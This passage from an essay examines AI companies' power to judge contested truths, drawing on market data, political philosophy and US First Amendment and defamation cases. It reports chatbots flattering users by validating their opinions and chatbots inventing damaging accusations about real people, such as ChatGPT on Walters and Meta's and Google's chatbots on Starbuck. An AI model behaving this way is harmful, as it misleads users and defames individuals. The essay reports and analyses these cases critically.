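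Users can also switch to another model. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, mostly because Gemini and Claude grew. People who dislike all the large companies can download an open model and retrain it. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues improved a small open model's responses until it persuaded people about as well as a version of GPT-4o. Most people will never retrain a model, but a newspaper, a church or a political party could do it for them.

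Some of these alternatives differ in outlook as well as ownership. xAI presented Grokipedia as a correction to Wikipedia's bias. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that many of its articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a considerable number diverged, and those showed a relative shift to the right. Conservatives who distrust Wikipedia now have somewhere else to look. A comparison of political slant doesn't show whether the new articles are more accurate.

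The most optimistic reply, that competition will reward accuracy because people will abandon a model that misleads them, probably holds for computer code, where a wrong answer fails visibly. For contested claims, customers would have to recognise the errors first, and the participants in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't. Customers may also prefer a model that agrees with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that one study found sycophantic chatbots validated users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and that users trusted and preferred them. Competition to satisfy that preference would spread power among more companies, but they would be selling each group the truth judgments it already likes.

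Grok's record gives little evidence that customers leave a chatbot over such failures. Its share of web visits to the seven chatbots was 2.6% in May 2025 and 2.4% in October, after both scandals. xAI released a stronger model in between, which may have hidden some losses, and the figures don't cover Grok's replies on X. Public outcry made xAI reverse its changes within days, and seems to have worked faster than lost business.

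### When the charge is stronger or weaker

On this evidence, the companies' truth judgments can fairly be called "speech governance" in the wider sense of the term, but not "censorship". "Centralised" describes the market better than the answers. Three companies receive most of the visits, but they do not follow a single set of rules, and users have been moving between them.

That could change without any merger. If the three largest companies all bought their lists of designated falsehoods from the same supplier, a wrong entry would reach nearly everyone who uses a major chatbot, and switching chatbots would not help. The charge of centralised speech governance would be stronger still if the list were secret and included open questions such as the origin of COVID-19. It is much weaker against a company that publishes a general rule about evidence, cites its sources and lets users ask for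 the other side. That company still exercises power, since no model is neutral, but its users can see how it does so and can argue back.

The ability to switch also matters less when somebody else has chosen the model. A patient using a clinic's chatbot, or an employee using the assistant built into office software, may not know which company's model is answering. Usually only the clinic or the employer can change supplier.

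## What would make these judgments legitimate?

A company's truth judgments can be a form of speech governance without being wrong. Courts, schools and medical boards also decide what counts as true for other people, and most people accept many of those decisions. Philosophers have long argued about when people should accept them. Most were thinking of governments rather than software companies, so their arguments need some adapting.

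### Rejecting a claim and silencing it

The classic argument against settling questions for other people comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an opinion the authorities want to suppress may be true, even if they are sure it is false, and that by refusing to hear it they treat their own certainty as absolute. He called this "an assumption of infallibility". He thought suppression did harm even when the opinion was false, because people who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it.

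In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that censors who suppress an opinion as dangerous, whether or not it is false, still claim to be infallible. They claim it about the danger, which people dispute as much as they dispute what is true. The argument also applies to a company that says it takes no position on vaccines and merely wants to reduce harm.

A model that rejects a claim and explains why mostly escapes this objection. Mill accepted that people would act on their opinions, and that they could presume an opinion true if nobody had managed to refute it in open debate. He objected to assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. A model leaves the debate open if it denies the vaccine claim, cites the large studies and responds to the user's counterarguments, but closes it by refusing to discuss the subject. The immunization method of Raza and colleagues rewards a model for either correcting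 a falsehood or refusing to engage, and Mill's argument is a reason to reward only the correction.

Explaining does not fully answer the objection. A user with a good argument may change the model's answer, but the next user will get the original one, because a conversation does not normally change the model itself. Only the company can do that, so users need a way to send it their arguments. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, but someone who asks a chatbot about euthanasia may never read anything by a committed supporter or opponent.

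Facebook's ban on posts calling the COVID-19 virus man-made fits Mill's description much better than a chatbot's denial does. The gap in average test scores fits a different part of his argument, that conflicting opinions often each contain part of the truth. If family income, schooling and discrimination each explain part of the gap, a model that names only one misleads people, even though that cause is real.

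### The marketplace of ideas

A later argument relies on competition between ideas. In a 1919 dissent, US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in the market. On this view, nobody needs to rule on false claims because they will eventually lose. Jiawei Zhang's *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) compares this theory with the way language models work. Ideas compete for acceptance in a marketplace, much as claims in a model's training text compete by how often they appear, and in both cases a popular claim can prevail over an accurate one.

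Zhang also describes criticisms of the theory. The legal scholar Stanley Ingber argued in 1984 that the market favours ideas that support existing power. Others have found that extra information can lead to worse decisions and that people judge claims by their political preferences. Holmes's test may also be circular, if "true" only means "whatever wins". The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also support the critics, because participants hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

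Zhang concludes that chatbot companies should have their models offer several perspectives, each with sufficient justification, rather than aim at a single true answer. Companies and regulators should also tolerate some falsehood where the reasons behind it are good enough. This would work well for the question of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, where a user learns more from the competing arguments than from a verdict. It helps less with vaccines and autism, because somebody still has to make a truth judgment about whether the case for a link is "sufficient".

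### Facts as a limit on politics

The political theorist Hannah Arendt worried more about authorities who can make the truth disappear than about authorities who are too sure of it. In her 1967 *New Yorker* essay "Truth and Politics", she distinguished truths of reasoning, such as those of geometry, from truths about events. If a government burned every geometry book, someone could work the theorems out again, but nobody could recover an event by reasoning once the witnesses and records were gone.

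Arendt told a story about Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister at the end of the First World War. When someone asked him what future historians would say about who was to blame for the war, he said he didn't know, but he was sure they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Arendt thought freedom of opinion means little unless people can find out facts like this. Politicians resent such facts because no vote or compromise can change them. Societies therefore need courts, universities and a press that are independent of the struggle for power, and people who report facts lose credibility when they join a side.

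Arendt's argument supports firm answers where the record is good. It is also a reason not to tie a model's answer on vaccines to a single agency such as the CDC, whose position changed with the government. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is also a question about an event, and China has withheld some of the records. The argument does not settle that question, but it is a good reason for a model that calls it unsettled to add who is withholding evidence. On test scores, the argument supports treating the published averages as fact, but not any explanation of them. It leaves the legality of euthanasia to politics, where Arendt thought opinions belonged.

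### Who decides what is controversial?

Arendt defends established facts, but somebody has to identify them. The American philosopher John Rawls addressed a similar problem with what he called public reason, the idea that people who exercise political power should justify it in terms that others can accept despite their different religions and philosophies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this idea assumes people disagree even when they reason normally. If they didn't, it would be hard to see why principles must be acceptable to others as well as correct.

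On factual matters, Rawls let people appeal to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Badano and Bonotti (2019) examine that phrase closely in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls applied the rule to government officials and candidates for office when they deal with fundamental political questions, and exempted the "background culture" of churches, universities and other associations. An AI company fits most naturally among those associations. The rule would apply to a public agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens on such questions, and a company could adopt it to test whether its defaults are fair to people who disagree.

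Jønch-Clausen and Kappel point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016) that Rawls never explained when science counts as uncontroversial. In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021), Kappel proposed that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. He admits that some rational, well-informed citizens may not accept this arrangement.

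Badano and Bonotti ask people to agree on standards rather than conclusions. Their standards are the ones the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed for a good theory, such as accuracy, consistency and the ability to lead to new findings. Two people can reach opposite conclusions and both give acceptable reasons, if neither makes a gross error by those standards. Badano and Bonotti think it is enough that a person of normal ability could have learned to check a vaccine study, even though most people cannot. They reject the stricter view that every citizen must accept the reason itself, because it would exclude too much science.

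Applied to a model's answers, the three views would produce different defaults:

| Claim | Experts must agree | Standards must be shared | Every citizen must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | Reject | Reject, since defending it means ignoring the large studies | Leave open |
| COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Leave open | Give the arguments for each origin | Leave open |
| Racism explains the test-score gap | Report the gap and leave its causes open | Give each explanation that fits the data | Report the gap at most |
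| Euthanasia should be legal | No scientific answer | Give both sides | Leave open |

Under the view in the right-hand column, any group of objectors can veto any finding, which makes it a poor guide for a product people consult about their health. The expert view is simpler to apply, but someone has to judge whether an agency is still "well-functioning", as happened with the CDC after it rewrote its page. A company can make this judgment more safely by comparing scientific bodies in several countries, since most of them have nothing to gain or lose from an American election.

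People who reject a finding may still deserve an explanation of it. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, argues that governments must justify the facts behind coercive laws as well as the values. Beliefs about facts are often part of people's identity, and nearly everyone relies on experts their group trusts. Borrowing a point from the philosopher Neil Levy, Bellolio suggests that people who trust the wrong experts may be unlucky rather than unreasonable. Laws need not accommodate the belief that vaccines cause autism, but the state still owes reasons to those who hold it. A chatbot could meet the same standard by giving doubters the same firm answer it gives everyone else, with evidence they can follow.

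### Controlling information for people's own good

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought that it can be right to keep information from people to improve their beliefs, which he called epistemic paternalism in a 1991 paper of that name. His main example is the American jury, and Pritchard (2013) quotes it at length in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*. Judges withhold some evidence because it would probably mislead the jurors, which protects them from their own "folly".

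Goldman judged such practices by whether people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. According to Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, Goldman also required good grounds for thinking that whoever controls the information is an expert. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, add that Goldman considered the controller's power, the scope of the control and citizens' rights.

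Croce explains two conditions set by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, a later defender of the idea. The people who interfere must be able to show that everyone affected is highly likely to be better off than under the alternatives. Their other reasons, such as moral ones, must support interfering or at least not count against it.

A model interferes with a user's inquiry when it silently leaves out studies because they might mislead, but hardly at all when it rejects a claim openly and cites its sources. The developer of a model that silently omits studies would find Ahlstrom-Vij's first condition hard to meet. On vaccines, the developer would have to show that hiding weak studies works better than explaining their flaws. Model immunization cannot meet the condition yet, because nobody has measured how often an immunized model rejects true claims. Hiding one side of the laboratory question would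 fail the condition because nobody knows which belief is true. The same goes for most explanations of the test-score gap, and on euthanasia there is no true belief to count.

Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel accept that Facebook's campaign against fake news was paternalistic but argue that it was permissible anyway, according to Bernal and Axtell's description of their chapter. Lee Basham, in the same collection, warns that politicians could use this kind of reasoning to justify almost any restriction on public knowledge.

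Croce doubts that expertise is the right qualification for controlling what others see. Experts can answer questions in their field, but this role requires knowing what will help the particular people affected. A good epidemiologist may not know how a frightened parent will react to a one-line denial. Pritchard argues for looking beyond the number of true beliefs people hold. A parent who understands why the studies rule out a large effect has gained more than one who has only learned that the claim is false.

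Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why better beliefs should justify interference. If they matter because they improve a person's life, the interference is ordinary paternalism and must be defended as such. If they matter only as knowledge, it is unclear why they should outweigh the person's freedom to inquire. Stopping someone from drinking bleach is easy to defend as paternalism. Correcting someone's opinion about where a virus came from does that person much less good, so it is harder for a company to justify.

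The comparison with juries also makes the companies look better than they should. A judge who keeps evidence from a jury applies published rules. Lawyers for both sides know what was excluded and can object, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. When a chatbot leaves out a study, usually nobody in the conversation knows.

### Expertise without authority

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American political philosopher David Estlund put the objection to rule by experts this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He held that authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that no group of experts can supply one, because reasonable people will always disagree about who the experts are.

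Estlund's question has less force when a user asks a chatbot about vaccines, because the user can ignore the reply. It has more force when somebody acts on the model's judgments. If a school marks essays with a model that treats the laboratory origin as false, a student who argues for it loses marks. The developer's experts then have something like a boss's authority over the student, and neither the student nor their parents agreed to that.

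Thomas Christiano, another democratic theorist, argues in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later work that citizens should choose society's aims and experts should help work out how to achieve them. Expert opinion would filter out policies that depend on theories no competent expert accepts. To keep experts from slipping in their own aims, Christiano relies partly on people in parties and interest groups who understand enough of a subject to check them.

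This fits the test-score gap well. Researchers can discard explanations that the data contradict, and citizens can decide which of the remaining inequalities are unfair. On euthanasia, experts can report how often safeguards fail, but citizens have to decide how many failures are too many. On vaccines and the laboratory question, experts do nearly all the work. But AI companies' users live in most of the world's countries and do not share a single political community, so they have no way to choose the aims that the experts are supposed to serve.

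In "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about power exercised through computer systems: what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. A good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another. A company that corrects the vaccine claim through a careful process has a good purpose and method, but people can still ask what entitles that company to do it. Lazar argues that the powerful owe the community an explanation good enough for its members to judge whether the power is legitimate.

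In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind wants developers to choose principles for AI that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. He doubts that developers should look for the one true morality. They might start from values that already have wide support, such as human rights. They might ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows what position they will have in society. Or they might combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

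People could reasonably vote on how a model should handle disputed evidence, though it would be absurd to vote on whether vaccines cause autism. The veil of ignorance is also a fairly good test of such rules. People who didn't know whether they would be virologists, doubters or parents deciding about a vaccine would have good reason to want a model that follows strong evidence and indicates when the evidence is weak, as it is on the laboratory question and on the causes of the test-score gap. They would be unlikely to choose a model that takes a side on euthanasia, because they might turn out to hold the opposite view.

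### Do private companies need legitimacy at all?

Companies can reply that governments need legitimacy because they can imprison people who disagree with them, whereas a chatbot is a product that users choose and can switch from if they dislike its answers. Nobody expects a newspaper or a church to justify its opinions to people who don't share them. Zhang adds that chatbots compete with other sources of information, and would reserve government action for the risks that competition fails to fix.

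The reply works for some products. If a church trains a chatbot on its own doctrine and says so, people who use it know what they are getting, and an atheist has no grounds to complain about its answers on euthanasia. Private companies' freedom to differ is also valuable in itself. Requiring every company to prove its right to make truth judgments could easily lead to a government licensing those judgments, which Mill would have opposed more strongly than any chatbot.

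But consent only justifies what people know about. Someone who accepts OpenAI's terms of service has agreed to use ChatGPT, but may not know that its developers, or a business building on its models, decided how it would treat a particular claim. Users also have no reason to leave over a false answer they can't detect.

Market power weakens the reply further but doesn't defeat it as long as users keep moving between the large companies. Switching helps less when those companies' models make the same factual mistake.

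The reply fails when somebody else has chosen the model. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that poor people consent to their government by not emigrating. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. An employee could resign over the office assistant's view of the laboratory question, but staying would not be meaningful consent. A pupil usually cannot leave at all. Someone seeking a disability benefit has only one government to apply to, and may never file the claim if the agency's chatbot gives the wrong answer about a medical condition.

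In these cases, whoever chose the model takes on part of the duty. A school that adopts a chatbot should be able to tell parents how it treats contested claims, just as it can for a textbook, and a public agency should meet the standards that apply to its own officials. Neither can do so unless the developer discloses enough. People who never chose to use a chatbot, such as those who came across Grok's replies on X, have consented even less. A scientist whose work a model wrongly dismisses cannot fix that by switching to a competitor.

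How much justification a company owes therefore depends on how easily people can avoid its judgments and how much they stand to lose. A company that offers a specialist chatbot with a declared outlook owes users little beyond honesty about that outlook. One that presents a general assistant as objective also owes users reasons for its judgments. A model used in a public service needs to meet nearly every standard a citizen could ask of an official.

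### Five tests

Most of these positions support the following tests, though they give them different weights.

1. Competence: the people or process behind a judgment should have a good record on claims of that kind, including a low rate of rejecting true ones. Goldman and Kappel rely on this test most, and Estlund denies that passing it is ever enough. No record of accuracy could qualify anyone to settle whether euthanasia should be legal.

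2. Public reasons: the company should publish its rules and evidence in terms that people who reject the conclusion can still follow. Goldman is the partial exception, since he accepts keeping evidence from jurors, but even they can find out that rules of evidence exist.

3. Contestability: outsiders should be able to challenge a judgment and get a reasoned answer. They need not be scientists. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, describes four legitimate ways for people to contest scientific claims, and looks most closely at objections based on values. A parent might accept every figure in a report on test scores and still object to what its authors chose to count as discrimination.

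4. Correction: when the evidence changes, the company should change the model quickly and tell the people who received the old answer, as far as it can. Facebook took 107 days to lift its ban on the "man-made" claim. A company passes this test more easily if it decides in advance what evidence would change its mind.

5. Independence from those with a stake: nobody should settle a claim if they gain or lose by the answer. Mill began his chapter by supposing that no one still needed persuading that rulers "not identified in interest with the people" should not prescribe opinions. The same suspicion falls on a vaccine manufacturer, on an official whose agency funded research in Wuhan, and on an AI company when the claim concerns the safety of its own products.

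## Does the law treat a model's truth judgments as the company's own speech?

Any American law that required one of these tests would have to satisfy the First Amendment. How hard that would be depends largely on whether a model's answers count as the speech of the company that trained it. If they do, a law dictating how OpenAI's models answer questions about vaccines is much like a law dictating what a newspaper prints. American courts haven't settled the question, so lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about a newspaper, a parade and social media feeds.

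### From a newspaper to a news feed

In 1972 Pat Tornillo, who led a Florida teachers' association, ran for the state legislature. The *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against him and declined to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law required newspapers that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply for free and as prominently as the attack, and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that compulsory replies took up space and money, and that editors might avoid controversy to escape this burden. It added that even a reply that cost nothing would intrude on the editors' choice of what to print and how to treat public issues, "whether fair or unfair".

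The argument about space doesn't apply to chatbots, because an extra paragraph costs the company almost nothing. The worry about avoidance still applies, since a company that had to attach a reply to every answer about euthanasia might train its model to decline the subject. The argument about editors' choices never depended on cost, so the low cost of adding text doesn't weaken it.

*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) concerned people who mostly arrange what others express. The organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade admitted nearly everyone but refused a group that wanted to march with a message of gay pride. The Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not make them include the group, even though the parade as a whole had no single clear message. This protection has limits. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points to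 a case in which a state could require a shopping centre to let students hand out pamphlets, since the owner of a shopping centre isn't expressing anything by running it.

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing some users' views, and the Supreme Court considered those laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Texas law barred platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, gave examples of posts that platforms could no longer disfavour under that law, including posts that discourage vaccination or make false claims of election fraud. She concluded that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their own content rules to their main feeds, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Texas said it wanted a better mix of opinion, but Kagan answered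 that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". On this reasoning, the First Amendment protected Facebook's ban on posts calling COVID-19 man-made, unless officials had coerced the company.

The decision leaves several questions open. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered, and Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the discussion of feeds was unnecessary to that result. Kagan also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any content rules, so the decision may not fully cover a chatbot that shifts its answers towards the politics it infers in a user. The privacy group EPIC reads the case narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, arguing that governments may still regulate rule-based curation if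 they have a valid reason, but that rebalancing opinion isn't a valid reason.

### What changes when the model writes the text

Facebook's feed consists of other people's posts, but a chatbot generates the answers it displays. In one respect this helps an AI company claim the answers as its own speech, since a newspaper's editorials are more obviously its speech than its selection of readers' letters. But an editor reads an editorial before printing it, while nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before the user does.

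Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She thought that if people at a platform decide to remove posts that take some position on public health, and build an algorithm to delete them, the First Amendment would protect their decision. But if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is hateful, she asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a particular view. She left the question unanswered. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar doubt in an opinion that Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, so four of the nine justices have expressed it.

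Barrett's two examples roughly match the two ways of building in a truth judgment. If a company puts "vaccines cause autism" on a list of falsehoods, it has made a choice about that claim, and the model carries it out. If the company instead tells its model to follow the best evidence, it leaves the answer on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory to the model, though it has still chosen the instruction, whereas no one has made any choice when a model invents a date.

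If courts adopted Barrett's distinction, a company would have its strongest case for protection when it had singled out a claim for rejection, even if it did so to please an advertiser. A general rule about evidence would get weaker protection, even though it is easier to defend in public.

Barrett also noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, might therefore be unable to claim a right to its own editorial judgment in an American court, though its American users would have a better First Amendment argument.

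### The case for protection

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues for full protection on two grounds. The first is that a company exercises editorial control when it makes decisions about training text, post-training and guardrails. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold takes this as evidence that people already treat a model's output as its maker's expression.

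Barthold thinks Barrett asked the wrong question. The painter Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves, yet the First Amendment protects paintings and libraries. The library is the better comparison because Pollock could look at a finished canvas and decide whether to show it, while a company releases a model without seeing the answers it will give.

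The other ground is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues from this that people also have a right to read what a chatbot writes.

The law professor Eugene Volokh considers listeners' rights the stronger ground. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), he accepts that a model has no self to express and no rights of its own. But the government may not stop people from reading Aristotle, even though the dead have no constitutional rights. He adds that people use models to produce their own speech, so restricting a model can be like restricting a camera. Volokh had already written about listeners' rights in a 2023 article with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson.

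It matters whether a court decides that the right belongs to the company or to its users. If it belongs to the company, a law that makes a model add the other side of an argument interferes with that right, as does a law that makes the model leave something out. If it belongs to users, a ban on discussing the laboratory origin of COVID-19 plainly violates it, but a law that only gave users more information, such as a notice of the claims a company told its model to reject, would take nothing away from them. Barthold would still object to any law that let officials choose the mix of views, because users can't weigh ideas for themselves if the government has adjusted the selection.

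### The case against

The law professor Peter Salib argues that model output is not protected speech. As Volokh summarises the argument, the makers of a general-purpose model aren't trying to communicate a message of their own, because they want the product to be able to produce almost anything. Another scholar, Dan Burk, compares model output to shapes in the clouds, in which people find a meaning that nobody put there. Salib is also concerned that if every output had full protection, governments would struggle to regulate even dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a biological weapon.

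TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in court. It said that models generate text by applying statistical methods to their training data, without human intent or expressive purpose.

Salib's argument is convincing for much of what models write. When a user asks for a limerick about a cat and then one about a dog, OpenAI isn't trying to say anything about either animal. The argument is much less convincing for truth judgments, because when a model follows its company's published rules or rejects the falsehoods on a training list, somebody intended it to. The cloud comparison fails in those cases, although it may still fit an answer that no rule anticipated.

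A company's marketing can also weaken its claim that a model's answers express its own point of view. OpenAI, for example, presents ChatGPT as objective by default. That probably wouldn't matter in court, since a newspaper that calls itself impartial keeps its speech rights, and the parade organisers won without having a clear message.

### What the courts have said so far

The first American court to consider the question closely did so in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which ran the role-playing chatbot service Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company after her teenage son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

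In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that its chatbots' output was speech at that stage of the case. She found that the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are expressive. Conway found Justice Barrett's opinion in Moody v. NetChoice instructive and thought Character.AI resembled Barrett's example of platform owners who leave decisions about content to an AI tool. She let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages.

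Conway decided only that the company hadn't yet shown that AI output is speech, though people often describe the ruling as a decision that it isn't. The parties later settled, as Barthold notes, so no higher court reviewed the point. Barthold also lists two 2025 rulings in social media disputes, one by a federal appeals court and one by a North Carolina state court, that relied on Barrett's opinion. Barthold complains that the judges treated the questions she raised as if she had answered them.

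Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the ruling plainly wrong on this point because stringing words together is speech. Goldman thinks the court could reasonably have asked who was speaking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology addressed that question in a brief in the same case, arguing that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of both its creators and its users. This seems a better account than either extreme, but it means a court may have to look at each kind of answer separately.

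Judges have had many chances to take the question further. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. But early rulings often rest on other grounds. In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, because parallel cases in state court wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

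### Why Section 230 may not help

Social media companies have a second protection, which comes from a statute rather than the Constitution. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts on Facebook that a neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook.

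The protection depends on the word "another". Volokh argues that a model composes its output, so a suit over that output concerns information the AI company itself provided. The statute also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. A company could reply that its model only recombines words from other people's writing, but Volokh points out that human authors do that too, and their work is still considered their own. Gorsuch similarly suggested in a 2023 hearing that text written by AI goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside the statute's protection.

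An output is easier to defend when a search tool quotes a sentence from a website and names the site, because the tool is passing on someone else's information. If the model summarises the page incorrectly, the error comes from the model and not the website. One group of companies is in both positions on X, where the network hosts users' accusations and Grok generates new ones in its replies.

An AI company that claims the full rights of an editor, by telling a court that its model's answers are its own expression, therefore risks losing Section 230's protection, which covers only content provided by someone else. Goldman suggests this may be why Character Technologies emphasised its users' right to listen. That argument let the company avoid saying whether it published the chatbot's words, which kept a defence available in other cases, including defamation suits.

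### Falsehoods about people

Defamation law holds speakers liable for some false statements, and the First Amendment allows this. The person suing must generally show that the defendant made a false statement of fact to at least one other person, and that the statement was of a kind that damages a reputation. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court added that a public official must prove the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The same rule now covers public figures, but private individuals can often win by proving that the defendant was careless.

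*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first defamation suit over a chatbot to reach a ruling on the evidence. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. No such accusation existed. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and soon established that the story was false, so the judge found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also hadn't proved that OpenAI was at fault or that the statement had harmed him.

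Volokh had argued eight months earlier that such warnings should not protect a company. A newspaper can't escape a libel suit by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories may be wrong, and AI companies advertise their models as reliable. Both positions can be right, because this journalist had unusually good reasons for doubt. The persuasion experiments suggest that ordinary users are less likely to catch a false claim.

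The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Under a settlement that August, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. A dispute about one false statement thus gave one activist influence over how Meta's models treat politics in general, and Meta's users had no say in the arrangement.

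Starbuck then sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. She has not found Google liable for anything. In refusing, she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and postponed newer questions, including Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. He says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Chatbots' accounts of how they were built are unreliable, but Adams would not rule the theory out before the parties had exchanged evidence. That exchange could force Google to produce documents about how it trained the model, which may matter more to other people than the verdict.

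These cases also give companies a reason to keep lists of designated falsehoods. Volokh argues that a company may not know about a false accusation the first time its model makes it, but it does once the victim complains. If the company then takes no reasonable steps and the model repeats the accusation, even a public figure may be able to win. The safest response is to stop the model from making that claim about that person. Some people will complain about true accusations, and a company that can't easily check will be tempted to block those too. People with lawyers will find it easier to get accusations against them onto such a list.

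Defamation law does very little about falsehoods that concern no one in particular. The false claim that vaccines cause autism would damage no individual's reputation, even if it appeared in a model's answers to every user. People who sue after acting on false information and suffering physical harm have usually lost. Tone describes a case in which two foragers ate poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. Tone, who writes for a free-speech group, wants courts to treat general information from chatbots the same way. He argues that companies would otherwise block whole subjects to avoid being sued. But a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to the user, and courts may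 eventually decide that this creates a duty of care.

### Protecting the judgment protects whoever makes it

The complaint that a few companies have too much power over public opinion predates chatbots. In 1974, Tornillo's supporters told the Supreme Court that most cities had only one newspaper, that national chains and columnists supplied much the same opinions everywhere, and that ordinary people could no longer respond. The Court described these arguments at length and allowed that they might have some validity, but it struck down the Florida law because its remedy relied on government compulsion.

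Under the same reasoning, the more fully courts treat an AI model's truth judgment as the company's own speech, the less the public can use the law to influence who makes it. A law requiring balanced panels of raters, or outside approval of a list of falsehoods, would interfere with the company's editorial choices. The company's size would make no difference, since *Moody* concerned platforms with more than two billion users each. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors, and warns that the First Amendment could become "a generalized veto on governance itself".

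That warning goes too far, because governments still have some tools. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court distinguished laws meant to change the mix of speech from laws meant to preserve competition, and said the prospects for the second kind are "entirely different". A government could block a merger between two chatbot companies, or challenge an agreement among the largest ones to use the same list of falsehoods, without deciding which claims are false. Two justices in *Tornillo* also noted that the decision did not rule out laws requiring a newspaper to retract a statement that a court has found defamatory. These tools affect how many companies there are and what they say about individuals, but not a company's independent judgment about what causes the gap in average test scores.

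Weaker speech protection wouldn't necessarily give the public more control either. Barthold argues that if a model's output were not speech, the government could dictate what models may and must say, and EFF warns that it could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. If a law had stopped OpenAI from deciding how its models answered the vaccine question in 2025, that decision might well have passed to the CDC, which changed its own answer that November.

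## When does government pressure on a model's answers become unlawful?

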